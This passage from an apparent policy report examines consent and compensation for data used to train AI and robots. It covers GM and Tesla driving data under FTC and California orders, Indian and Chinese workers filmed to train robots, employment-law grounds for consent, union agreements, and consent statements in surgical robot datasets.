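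GM settled within days, again without admitting liability. Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), dated 12 May, requires it to pay $12.75 million and imposes consent and deletion duties similar to the FTC's. In late October, GM agreed to pay another $220 million to three dozen states over the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The two state settlements total more than 11 times what GM reportedly earned from the sales.

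### Does the FTC order cover training inside GM?

The FTC order requires GM to have drivers' consent to use their driving data internally as well as to disclose it. But it exempts research and work to develop, improve or repair products and technology or make them safer. The order does not name AI training, but building an eyes-off driving system is plainly developing technology, so GM appears not to need consent to train one on the data.

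Under the exemption, GM may not use the data for marketing and may share only de-identified data with third parties. However, the order does not count a contractor that works solely on GM's instructions as a third party, so a labelling company working on those terms could receive data that still identifies drivers.

The same exemption weakens other parts of the order. GM must normally use data only for the purpose it was collected for, but may also use it in any way the consent provision permits, including for product development. GM may also keep old data it needs for such research, though the deletion rule is unclear on this point because a later clause requires GM to delete old data it has not de-identified.

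Much training data falls outside the order. Its definition of covered driver data includes precise location and certain events that GM can link to a person, such as hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. It does not mention camera video or ordinary steering. A video clip stamped with coordinates would be covered, as would a record of hard braking stored under a VIN, but data from an ordinary motorway drive, stored without its location, probably would not be.

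The FTC told commenters that the order "ensures that collection only occurs within the bounds to which consumers have consented". This describes the sale of data to brokers well, but the text of the order does not support it for product development.

Drivers who object to their data being used for training still have some control. The order requires GM to let them switch off location collection where the car has the technology, and to stop collecting any data remotely if they leave OnStar. Neither provision has an exception for research, although GM may still collect data for safety problems and software updates. A driver can therefore keep new data out of GM's development work, but may have to give up crash assistance.

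GM's promise to ask before collecting video appears to go further than the order requires. But the promise has some legal force, because the order forbids GM to misrepresent what it collects from vehicles when the data can be linked to a consumer. If GM collected video that could be linked to drivers who had refused, the FTC could act on the broken promise even where the order did not require consent.

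California's judgment contains the same exemption for product development but preserves any greater protection in state law, so the purpose limitation rule still applies. California's regulations give the example of a company that collects files for cloud storage and then uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service, which is probably incompatible with the original purpose. GM could argue that automated driving is closely related to a connected car, and that it now discloses this use. That argument is stronger for data from Super Cruise than for the location of someone who subscribed only for crash assistance.

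### One setting and several drivers

Even where a manufacturer asks for consent, it usually asks one person. The argument that this is not enough can be set out in four steps:

1. Data from a car can record how the person at the wheel drives, where they go and who is nearby.
2. Only that person, or someone entitled to act for them, can consent on their behalf.
3. A single setting for the car records one person's choice.
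4. Other people drive the car or appear in its clips without having made that choice or authorised anyone to make it for them.

A car's data-sharing setting cannot show that everyone in the recordings has consented. Training on the recordings may still be lawful, because a company may have a legal ground other than consent, as it usually must for pedestrians. Drivers are a more practical test of consent because a manufacturer could ask them for it.

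Suppose a mother agrees to share clips from a family car that her husband and adult son also drive. She may reasonably make many household decisions, including which car to buy, but that does not entitle her to consent to the use of her husband's driving records. The setting reflects his choice only if he knows about it and agrees. If anyone with the car can change the setting, the son could also switch on sharing that his mother had refused.

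GM and Tesla both recognise that one customer's choices about data can affect other people, and both leave the customer to deal with this. GM asks customers who lend their car to tell the driver about its privacy statement and the choices they have made. Tesla makes customers responsible for confirming that occupants consent to sharing sound recordings, but gives no such instruction for fleet-learning video.

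Manufacturers could instead ask each driver, for example through the profiles that already adjust seats and mirrors. They would not necessarily lose much data. Suppose three people drive a car equally often, and each has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing. If the manufacturer collected clips only when all three had agreed, it could use 0.7³, or 34 per cent, of such cars. If it collected clips only while a willing driver was at the wheel, it could use 70 per cent of the driving. But the car would have to identify the driver, which would create a new record about the family.

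The argument is much stronger for rental cars. A car rented for three days at a time could have more than 100 drivers in a year, and none of them has any family understanding with the person who chose the data-sharing setting, who may be an employee of the rental company or an earlier customer. The FTC's order and the California judgment do not protect these drivers, because both exclude vehicles used by fleet and daily rental companies. Both also exclude cars that businesses own, so an employee who drives a company car has no rights under either. The simplest remedy would be to turn sharing off after every rental and let each new driver decide.

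If the seller of a used car agreed to share video and that setting survives the sale, the manufacturer can receive video of the buyer's driving for years based on the seller's consent. Tesla offers a factory reset that removes the seller's personal data, but Tesla does not specify in its notice whether this also resets the sharing choice. GM urges sellers to delete their data and contact the company to transfer or cancel the account.

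For data that needs consent under the FTC's order, GM probably could not rely on the seller's consent to cover the buyer. The order requires consent from "the relevant U.S. consumer", and GM's records must show the notice that the individual saw. A record that the seller agreed in 2026 would not show that the buyer agreed in 2029. The order does not define who the relevant consumer is when several people share a car, so it is less certain whose consent GM would need in the family's case.

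### The reply that unlinked clips need no consent

Manufacturers can argue that these concerns about consent do not matter if they cannot tell whose car a clip came from. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and the FTC's order does not cover data that GM has de-identified. The argument is persuasive for clips such as a ten-second view of a roundabout with no name, place or time, because it is hard to see what a driver loses if the clip helps software recognise a give-way sign.

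Tesla's notice uses a looser standard for anonymity than European law. Tesla reserves the right to use, for any purpose, information that does not "on its own" identify someone. Under the GDPR, a clip that starts in a driveway may still be personal data after Tesla has removed the VIN.

In the EU, a car maker that succeeds in anonymizing its clips may still need the customer's agreement, though not necessarily every driver's. The ePrivacy rule on retrieving information from a device applies whether or not the information is personal, and the Data Act requires a contract with the user before a manufacturer uses non-personal data.

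The protection that unlinking gives people also depends on the staff who handle the clips. In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described footage of a naked man approaching a car, and of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Some of the employees worked on labelling, which requires people to view what the cars have sent.

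Tesla's privacy notice at the time assured customers that camera recordings were anonymous. But seven former employees told Reuters that the program they used at work could show where a recording was made, which could reveal where an owner lived. If they were right, separating recordings from customers' accounts did not make the recordings anonymous in practice.

Reuters contacted more than 300 former Tesla employees, and just over a dozen agreed to answer questions. It did not obtain any of the shared recordings. Some of those who answered said they had seen colleagues share clips only for legitimate work, such as asking for help with a label. Reuters could not determine how widespread improper sharing was or whether it continued. Tesla did not respond to its questions.

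The day after the report appeared, a Tesla owner in San Francisco filed a proposed class action against the company. In its February 2026 notice, Tesla still describes fleet-learning clips as anonymous but does not tell customers whether the people who label them can see a location. Tesla could make its assurance easier to believe by removing coordinates before anyone views a clip and logging every viewing, neither of which would require a driver's name.

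## Consent from workers who teach robots

A factory worker who refuses to wear a camera may be disobeying an order, whereas car owners can usually refuse to share video and still drive. NPR's October report *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, southern India, for $90 a month. Men handed out cameras and smart glasses at the factory, and Kirubakaran said it was the third time she had had to wear one. She did not know that the footage would help train robots to do her job until NPR told her.

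Staff at the data company Objectways in Karur took jobs filming themselves chopping onions in a fake kitchen, so they had a chance to decide whether to make the videos. Robot developers can also use first-person video from other workers in Karur who had no such chance.

### What factories told their workers

The most detailed accounts come from two garment factories near Delhi, owned by two unconnected companies, Pearl Global Industries and Pearl Apparel. In March and April 2026, workers there wore head cameras from the startup Egolab.AI for about two weeks. *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (The India Forum, 2026), first published by openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 of the workers.

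The workers heard several explanations for the recordings. Personnel staff told some of them that customers would see the quality of their sewing and place more orders. A supervisor told one tailor that the recordings were for "training" but did not mention robots. A personnel manager at Pearl Apparel said senior management had not told them the purpose either. Ankush Yadav, a young tailor, learned more by opening a camera with friends and reading its memory card on a phone. The card held three-minute clips of their hands, their work and their conversations.

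Egolab's documents describe the camera wearers as volunteers. But Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* reports that workers at Pearl Global said nobody had obtained their verbal or written consent. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had taken consent to use the device "in our own way", and did not elaborate. Even if that is true, workers who agreed to wear a camera did not necessarily agree to the sale of the footage.

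Factory owners had more to gain than the workers did. At the two Pearl factories, the workers got a carton of mango drink. Egolab offered factory owners free reports, made from the same footage, on how their staff spent the day. A sample report put idle time at 2.2 hours per worker per day and noted that people had gathered near one camera wearer in the afternoon. Other factories took payment for the recordings, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, a summary of a *Guardian* investigation. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) adds that data companies typically negotiate with managers, and that factory owners worried about their margins have resisted direct payments to workers.

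Many workers soon stopped cooperating. The cameras grew hot and gave people headaches, and workers who took them off to go to the toilet often didn't put them back on. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that no one had worn a camera for a full shift. Both factories then dropped the trial. Strikes over pay were disrupting the area at the time, so the workers' resistance may not have been the only reason.

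### People who record for pay

Other collectors know they are teaching robots. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes a grocer who wore a camera in his shop for Instawork, an American staffing company. Instawork's representatives explained the project and the vendors agreed, but nobody signed anything. After five days, the grocer had received two days' pay. He has no document showing who may buy the footage or how he could withdraw it. The camera also recorded his customers handing over money.

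Household chores are an easier subject because people can film them at home. A woman in Chennai slices mangoes with a phone strapped to her head, and an app warns her when her hands are out of view. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) reports that she earns 250 rupees, a little over $2, for an hour of video. The same article describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate at Objectways' studio who records about six hours of footage a day, much of it of towels, in about 90 clips of roughly four minutes each.

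China collects data on a larger scale and often with public money. It had at least 30 collection centres by the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. One teleoperator in Beijing, a former art teacher, told All About Industries that she repeats the same movements for eight hours a day.

Collection is also spreading beyond the centres. Rest of World reports that the online retailer JD.com wants to gather 10 million hours of training data over two years in Suqian, where it pays residents to film their chores. It plans to eventually involve 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 other people. In Guangdong, workers in dozens of factories wear head cameras and wrist sensors for two data vendors. Some factory owners hesitate because the equipment may slow production. One vendor pays owners for the data and tells them that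 the trained robots will one day work in their factories.

| Who records | Task | Reported pay | How they came to record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer in Karur | Her usual factory job | $90 a month in wages | On instruction, without an explanation | NPR |
| Garment workers near Delhi | Their usual factory jobs | Wages and a carton of mango drink | On instruction, according to the workers | The India Forum |
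| Woman in Chennai | Chores at home | 250 rupees (over $2) an hour | Paid work through an app | Dawn |
| Woman in Shandong | Chores at home, six hours a day | 20 yuan ($3) an hour | Paid work she could do while caring for her son | Rest of World |
| Chinese collectors wearing sensors | Tasks in homes, shops and factories | About 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day | Recruitment on social media | The Standard |

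Kirubakaran works from about nine to six, six days a week, so her wage comes to roughly 40 cents an hour. The woman in Chennai earns more than five times as much for each hour of video. She can also stop recording without losing another job.

A person filmed doing chores in a home may be an employee, and so may not be free to refuse. India's IT ministry is examining how the company Pronto collects first-person video from domestic workers. The Human Rights Research Center criticises the arrangement because the privacy rules all concern the customer and largely leave out the worker wearing the camera.

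### Whether an employee can consent

The argument against relying on consent in a factory has these steps:

1. Consent is valid only if the person can refuse without penalty.
2. An employee whose employer orders them to wear a camera cannot refuse without penalty, or has good reason to fear one.
3. The employee's agreement is therefore not valid consent.
4. A company can use consent as its legal ground only if the consent is valid.
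5. Consent is therefore the wrong legal ground for filming employees on their employer's orders.

Under the GDPR, the first and fourth steps are settled law, so the argument depends on the second, which Europe's data protection authorities largely accept. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board says employees are unlikely to be able to respond freely when an employer asks to switch on cameras at work. It concludes that consent should not be the legal basis for most processing of employees' data, and it extends the warning to future employees.

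The EDPB allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew records part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. A factory could similarly move packers who decline to a line without cameras, at the same pay. It could also offer a bonus for recording, since workers who turned it down would keep their existing wage. The choice would be more credible if someone other than the supervisor collected the answers, as union gatekeepers do for airline pilots.

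The Delhi workers' refusal doesn't disprove the second step, even though none of the reports mentions a punishment. They refused by leaving cameras off after a toilet break, while supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on. If they had been free to refuse, they could have said no on the first morning.

The filming could still be lawful if consent is rejected as its legal basis, since a European employer could try to rely on legitimate interests instead. The workers could object, but they would lose even the formal right to withdraw their agreement. An employer might therefore welcome the argument against consent as a reason to stop asking for it.

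People hired as demonstrators are a harder case. The graduate in the Objectways studio can't refuse the camera and keep her job either, so the second step seems to invalidate her consent too. That looks odd, since she took the job to make recordings. Under the GDPR, the explanation would be that her employer does not need her consent for the ordinary recordings. A company may process someone's personal data when this is necessary to perform a contract with that person, and a studio cannot employ someone to record demonstrations without recording them.

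This legal ground covers only what the job requires. It would probably cover filming the towels and sending the video to the client who ordered it, but not publishing the employee's face for anyone to download. Consent can work for such extra uses, because an employee can refuse them and keep doing the job.

An employer cannot avoid the problem by adding "data collection" to every packer's job description. The aprons need packing whether or not anyone films it, so filming is not necessary to the job and the argument still holds for the packer. For the demonstrator, consent is unnecessary for the central task but useful for the rest.

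### India's employment clause

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but most of its privacy rules, including those on consent, do not take effect until mid-2027. The filming in Karur and Delhi took place before then. Once the rules apply, a company will need one of two grounds to process personal data: consent that is free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, or one of the "legitimate uses" listed in the Act. The list has no general equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" basis, so a factory that cannot obtain free consent will have few alternatives.

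The most relevant provision, section 7(i), permits processing "for the purposes of employment" or to safeguard the employer from loss or liability. Its examples include preventing corporate espionage, protecting trade secrets and providing a benefit that an employee has asked for.

The better reading of this clause is that it does not cover selling footage of people at work. The test is what the data is for, and a sale to an AI company does nothing to manage, pay or protect the people in the video. None of the Act's examples involves earning money from employees' data. A factory could argue that the footage qualifies because it was recorded during paid hours on the employer's instructions, and that the income helps to keep the factory open. But if extra income were enough, the clause would also let an employer sell its staff's home addresses.

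Egolab's productivity reports fit the clause more easily, since supervising work is part of employing people. A factory might therefore film its staff to measure idle time and later let the data company reuse the footage, but that reuse would need its own justification. The data company would also find it hard to rely on the clause, because it does not employ the workers.

The Act applies to the recordings only if they are personal data. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology and society, told Scroll that such footage falls outside the Act because it doesn't matter whose hand is making the cloth. She may be right about blurred, silent clips in a large dataset, but her argument is not convincing for the original recordings from Pearl Global, where the collectors wrote each camera's serial number next to the worker's staff ID. Those recordings also contained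 voices, and people can sometimes be identified by their movements alone.

A developer could instead rely on the Act's research exemption, which will apply only if the processing meets government standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about the individuals in it. A company that gives factory owners a report on their best and worst workers would struggle to meet the second condition.

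### HABIT's written consent

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more careful effort to collect data for teaching robots to work beside people. In each demonstration, one person operates a two-armed robot with a headset's hand controllers while another hands it objects, shares its table or points to what it should pick up. The dataset contains 10,563 demonstrations, or 164 hours, and about ten people appear in it.

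The workers were all full-time employees hired to collect data. Each signed a consent form, dated December 2025, before the team kept any recordings of them. The form explained the five cameras, the physical risks and the plan to publish the dataset under a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute it. The employees received their normal salary, which was above the minimum wage, and no separate payment. They rested for 15 minutes after every 45 minutes of work, partly because the head camera is uncomfortable.

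Workers could refuse or withdraw at any time, with a guarantee in the consent form that this would not affect their employment or performance evaluations. If a worker withdrew before publication, the team would delete every recording of them, including backups. After publication, the team promises to remove the recordings from the copies it controls within 14 business days and to stop using them in its own training. It warns that it cannot recall copies others have already downloaded.

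The form allowed the team to publish identifiable video, but the team blurred all faces anyway and measured the effect on training. In 20 attempts at each of six tasks, robots trained on blurred video had either the same number of successes as robots trained on the original video or one more. The sample is small, and the tasks depend more on posture and arm movements than on facial expressions. Even so, a developer with similar tasks would struggle to justify publishing its workers' faces.

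Before collection began, the principal investigator, a senior leader from outside the collection team and a data security reviewer assessed the project's risks, including coercion. This gave employees someone other than their own manager to complain to. But the investigator was reviewing a project they had submitted themselves, the senior leader belonged to the organisation that employed the staff and wanted the dataset, and the project did not need approval from anyone outside the organisation.

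Internal reviewers also cannot easily test the promise that refusal has no consequences. The participants' job was to collect data, so it is unclear what work would remain for someone who refused to appear on camera. Song and colleagues do not report whether anyone refused or withdrew. An outside reviewer could have asked the staff privately what they thought would happen if they refused or withdrew.

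The ethics statement focuses on the people on camera and does not separately discuss the robot's operators, whose hand movements became the robot's recorded actions. The same employees may have done both jobs, but the form would be clearer if it covered both kinds of recording.

### Works councils and unions

Even a worker who is free to refuse may have little reason to do so. Suppose a company offers each of 1,000 workers $100 for recordings and needs any 900 of them to train a robot. If it succeeds, each worker will lose $1,000 in future wages. One refusal won't stop the project, so each worker does better by taking the $100. But if they all accept, each is $900 worse off than if they had all refused. Individual consent cannot solve this problem, even when it is freely given, but an agreement covering the whole workforce might.

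German law gives employees a collective say before filming starts. In workplaces with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council, a body that represents them separately from any union. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, so the rule would cover a head camera even if the employer only wanted to train robots.

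If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council could use this process to seek a ban on productivity scores, a right for individual workers to decline, and limits on who may buy the footage. Since 2021, it has also been able to bring in an outside expert when it has to assess AI, normally at the employer's expense.

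The works council has power over monitoring but not over the sale of data as such, and the conciliation board may impose a compromise that the workers dislike. Works councils also generally cannot negotiate pay that union agreements normally cover. Even with the council's approval, the filming still needs a legal ground, because the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that workplace agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary standards.

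Unions can bargain over pay and jobs as well as cameras. The union at Hyundai Motor, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, was prepared to strike for protection against the planned use of humanoid robots, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement in August 2026, after strikes that reduced Hyundai's production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports that both promised to share information on new projects and respond jointly to technologies such as robotics. Hyundai will also hire 500 production workers over two years, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*.

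The Korea Times mentions no clause on recording workers to train robots. The promise to share information could still help the union find out about such a plan before it starts. The union was strong because it could stop the production line, which home recorders and market vendors cannot do.

American unions have negotiated more specific terms on AI, mostly outside manual work. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The article also reports that workers at the video game company ZeniMax won a clause requiring AI to support workers rather than replace them. Lawyers at Jackson Lewis expect entertainment unions to keep pressing employers on training data after signing agreements in 2026.

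The closest precedent for robot demonstrations is the video game agreement that the performers' union SAG-AFTRA ratified in July 2025, because it covers people whose movements a studio records. It requires consent and disclosure before a company uses a digital replica of a performer, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. A replica imitates an identifiable performer, but a robot policy blends the movements of thousands of people, so a factory union would need a clause that covers training even when nobody can recognise the worker in the result.

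Some evidence suggests that contract terms give workers more influence. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) analyses a 2025 survey of union members and counts up to six kinds of contract provision on automated management and surveillance. For each additional provision, members' agreement that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. The analysis adjusts for members' demographics, sector and union, but stronger local branches may win both better contracts and more influence.

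### Hourly pay, royalties and shared funds

The reported schemes pay by the hour or the day, if they pay at all. Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend between $1.5 billion and $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of first-person video. If the low spending figure goes with the low number of hours, and the high with the high, buyers would pay $15 to $50 an hour. The people recording at home in India and China receive $2 to $3 an hour. The difference has to cover equipment, rejected clips and labelling as well as profit, so it does not show how much more a vendor could afford to pay.

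Hourly pay is simple, and workers receive it even if no robot learns the task. But they are paid only once for a file that the vendor can sell repeatedly.

A royalty would give workers part of each sale. Suppose 1,000 people record 100 hours each, and a vendor sells the whole collection for $15 an hour, or $1.5 million. A 10 per cent royalty would come to $150 per person, or $1.50 per recorded hour. A second sale at the same price would double that, but if nobody bought the data, the workers would get nothing. They would also have to trust the vendor's accounts. Shao reports that the gig-work startup Memories.ai, for example, declines to name its customers because of confidentiality agreements. The vendor would also have to keep each person's name linked to their recordings for years, which makes the data less private.

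With a shared fund, the vendor would pay the same $150,000 into an account for the whole workforce. Nobody would need to track who recorded which clip or how much each clip improved the robot, and the fund could help people who lost their jobs but had never worn a camera. But if the money were split equally among 10,000 workers, each would get $15. Someone would also have to run the fund, and a fund controlled by the factory owner would be little better than a payment to the owner.

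Compensation for losing a job addresses the harm more directly. A contract for hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas provides $2,000 for each year of service when technology eliminates a job, according to the blogger allimpact in *Artificial intelligence from a union perspective*. A worker with ten years' service would receive $20,000, far more than the royalty in the example, though an Indian factory could hardly pay American rates. The best combination may be extra hourly pay for recording and severance pay for anyone the robots replace. Neither requires tracing a robot's skill to a particular worker.

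### Will the robots replace them?

Some workers object to being recorded, whatever the pay, because they don't want to help build their replacements. A tailor at Pearl Global said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. A roadside flower garland maker in Bengaluru, who has been paid to wear a phone on her head, expects the next generation in her trade to have a problem.

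Robots may be too expensive to replace many workers in India in the near future. Kapoor told NPR that humans are cheaper to run than robots, and Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, also expects robots to cost more than Indian labour. Shankar has a business reason to reassure the people he films, but Kapoor, who calls the factory filming exploitation, does not. Electricity, which is expensive and unreliable in parts of India, adds to the cost.

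Tesla's Optimus robot costs about $50,000 to $60,000 to build, according to an estimate reported in *로봇이 공장에 들어오려면* (홍, 2026). That equals 46 to 56 years of Kirubakaran's wages. Even if one robot could work three shifts a day at her speed, the saved wages would take 15 to 19 years to cover the hardware alone. In a country where a packer earns $40,000 a year, a robot working a single shift would cover that cost in 15 to 18 months.

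Robots are also becoming more capable. 홍 reports that in a parcel-sorting contest in May 2026, a robot from the American company Figure took 2.83 seconds per parcel, while a human took 2.79. Such results are still uncommon in factories. China shipped 23,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but the head of a Beijing training centre told The Standard that fewer than 5 per cent could do practical work on a production line. He blamed a shortage of good training data, which the cameras in Karur are meant to supply.

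Low wages protect Indian workers' jobs only while their factories keep the orders. Kirubakaran packs aprons for a foreign brand. If robots make packing and sewing cheap in the countries where the aprons are sold, the brand could move the work there, and she could lose her job even if no robot is ever used in Karur.

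## Surgical robots and the rules for medical data

Although surgeons are much harder to replace than the apron packers of Karur, they have hardly any more say over recordings of their work. Surgical robots record both the patient and the surgeon, but lawmakers wrote the rules on medical data to protect the patient.

### What a surgical robot records

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console, watches the view from an endoscope (a camera inserted through a small cut) and moves two hand controllers to steer the instruments inside the patient. Because this is teleoperation, an ordinary operation can produce the pairs of observations and actions that behavioural cloning needs.

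*Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (Borgioli et al., 2024) describes recordings of seven surgeons separating gallbladders from pig livers with a research version of the da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The researchers recorded video from both lenses of the endoscope at 60 frames a second, and the positions of the robot's arms and the surgeon's controllers 100 times a second. They also logged the use of four pedals, which let the surgeon move the camera, disconnect the controllers to reposition them, or send current through an instrument to cut or seal tissue.

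Commercial robots also log events, such as which instrument was on which arm and when. According to R&D World, the newer da Vinci 5 sends video, motion and system data to a service called Case Insights, which gives surgeons feedback on their operations. Intuitive has also announced a login that lets surgeons identify themselves at the console by tapping their phones. The login improves security and ties each recording to a named person.

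The patient, the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer can all claim an interest in a surgical robot's record of an operation. The record shows the patient's body and the surgeon's judgement. The hospital keeps the medical file and usually owns or leases the robot, which makes it the user under the EU's Data Act. The manufacturer may run the servers.

People disagree about who should own surgical video. In an interview study, *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording*, 12 of 13 clinicians and patients favoured the hospital. The other, a senior doctor, favoured the patient, so nobody chose the surgeon. But *Computer vision in surgery* cites a study of 49 patients in which 88 per cent thought any ownership belonged to them. That study concerned a hypothetical "black box" that would record everything in the operating theatre, which may have made patients more protective.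 The patients in the interview study saw little use in owning the rights to a video, yet all but one of the 13 participants wanted patients to be able to see their own videos.

### A robot taught by research assistants

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot at Johns Hopkins University to carry out part of a gallbladder removal. The upper layer of its software chooses the next instruction in ordinary language, either a task or a correction, and the lower layer turns that instruction into movements. The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, place three clips on each of two tubes and cut both tubes, returning to a starting position after each clip or cut, for a total of 17 tasks. It succeeded without human help on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It corrected its own mistakes about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science.

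The gallbladders came from pigs and were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Clipping and cutting make up only about three of the eleven steps that Oh and colleagues list for a complete removal. Eight successes are also a small sample, since a robot that succeeded 70 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.7⁸) of completing eight in a row.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the training data for the autonomous surgical robot SRT-H, reports that two "non-clinical research assistants", trained by a surgical resident, made the recordings. They recorded about 18,300 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, some 20 hours in total, and SRT-H learned from more than 16,000 demonstrations. One assistant made 94 per cent of the published collection, so the robot learned mainly from one person who was not a surgeon. The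 Robot Report, by contrast, wrote that the robot learned from videos of university surgeons.

The assistants worked much like teleoperators in a collection hall. They repeated each task many times on the same tissue, using clips that did not lock and never fully closing the scissors. The team then edited the recorded angle of the scissors to complete the cut. About 5,200 of the demonstrations start from a bad position and show how to recover, so they serve the same purpose as takeovers.

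Hansen and colleagues sorted the public files by assistant. Anyone can calculate from the published totals that a standard demonstration took one assistant 3.9 seconds on average and the other 4.8. A different mix of tasks may explain the gap, but an employer could compare two surgeons in the same way.

### Later results

By September 2026, researchers were also testing trained policies inside living bodies. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy for removing an appendix by keyhole surgery with two robot arms. The policy learned from demonstrations recorded with equipment mounted on the surgical instruments, so collecting them did not require a robot. Data could therefore also be collected during the many operations that surgeons perform without robots.

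Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, tested whether a large pool of surgical data makes robot policies more reliable. They trained a model called GR00T-H on 601 hours of recordings from many robots, then adapted it to particular tasks. The adapted model stitched a wound in a silicone pad from start to finish in 5 of 20 attempts, while three competing models never finished. On pork belly, where the team tested each of the 29 steps of a stitch separately, it succeeded 64 per cent of the time on average. It was worst at cutting the thread, with two or three successes in ten. Nelson and colleagues say these results fall well below what reliable autonomous surgery would need, and that the model cannot detect torn tissue or a patient who moves.

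### Consent in the open datasets

GR00T-H's training data comes from Open-H, a public collection of 780 hours from more than 50 institutions. Of these, 499 hours show operations on human patients, and CMR Surgical, the British maker of the Versius robot, supplied 489 hours. The licence lets anyone copy the recordings and use them commercially. CMR describes its contribution as anonymised in a company statement carried by Surgical Robotics Technology's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI with NVIDIA*.

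Nelson and colleagues include no statement on ethics approval or on consent from patients or surgeons. The contributing hospitals may have obtained both, but someone who downloads the data cannot tell from the paper. Each dataset has a description that records the robot type, collection method and operator's skill level, but the paper does not list a field for consent.

Intuitive has released its own collection of more than 840 hours of video from 155 company training sessions, in which trainee and expert surgeons operated on pig tissue (Zia, Berniker and colleagues, 2025, *Surgical Visual Understanding (SurgVU) Dataset*). The recordings raise no question of patient privacy because they involve no human patients, but the paper includes no statement on the surgeons' consent. Zia and colleagues propose using the videos to develop measures of surgical skill, though trainees who came to learn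 the robot might not expect strangers to assess their performance.

Researchers who reuse old recordings often rely on whatever consent the original team obtained. In *SurgViVQA*, Drago and Carlini (2025) used published surgical videos and sought no new consent because the original investigators had obtained it "where applicable". It is unclear from this phrase which cases were covered. *Surgeons vs. Computer Vision* (2025) takes a stricter approach. Its participants gave informed consent, but the team shares its videos of kidney operations only on request and for non-commercial use because the ethics approval did not cover open release.

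| Dataset | Who or what it records | Consent statement in the paper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-H | Operations on patients, and laboratory work by surgeons and researchers | None | Nelson and colleagues |
| SurgVU | Surgeons training on pig tissue | None | Zia and colleagues |
| ImitateCholec | Two research assistants working on pig gallbladders | None | Hansen and colleagues |
| REAL-Colon-VQA | Reused colonoscopy videos | Original consent "where applicable" | Drago and Carlini |
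| RAPN | Kidney operations | Participants consented, but approval excluded open release | *Surgeons vs. Computer Vision* |

Some open datasets avoid using patients. *MiDAS* (2026) covers bench exercises and hernia repairs on artificial models, and records the operator's console movements and pedal presses. Such data is easier to publish lawfully, but it contains no bleeding or unusual anatomy. Hansen and colleagues likewise excluded about 10 per cent of their pig tissue because the tubes crossed or branched. Developers who want a robot to handle such cases will eventually need recordings of real patients.

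### American rules on patient data

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital may use identifiable records without asking the patient for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include reviewing quality and training staff. Developing another company's robot is not one of these purposes, so the developer needs the patient's written authorisation, a research exception or data that no longer identifies the patient. A manufacturer that handles records for a hospital may use them only as its contract with the hospital allows, so it needs the hospital's permission even to de-identify them for its own purposes.

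HIPAA offers two methods of de-identification. Under the safe harbour method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and full-face pictures, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what is left. For an endoscope video, this means deleting the date stamp and any footage of the patient's face from before the camera entered the body. Under the other, a qualified expert analyses the data and documents that the risk of identifying the patient is very small. Once the hospital has used either method, HIPAA no longer applies to the recording, and the hospital may sell or publish it.

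Under either method, a file can count as de-identified with the surgeon's name still attached. The safe harbour list covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The US health department confirms in its guidance that hospitals need not remove doctors' names.

The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, adds a further check by requiring review by an ethics committee called an institutional review board. The board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, researchers must also show that they could not practicably do it with non-identifiable data. Where appropriate, they must inform participants afterwards. Studies that use only existing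 data from which researchers cannot readily identify anyone generally fall outside the rule, as does much of the research that companies fund themselves.

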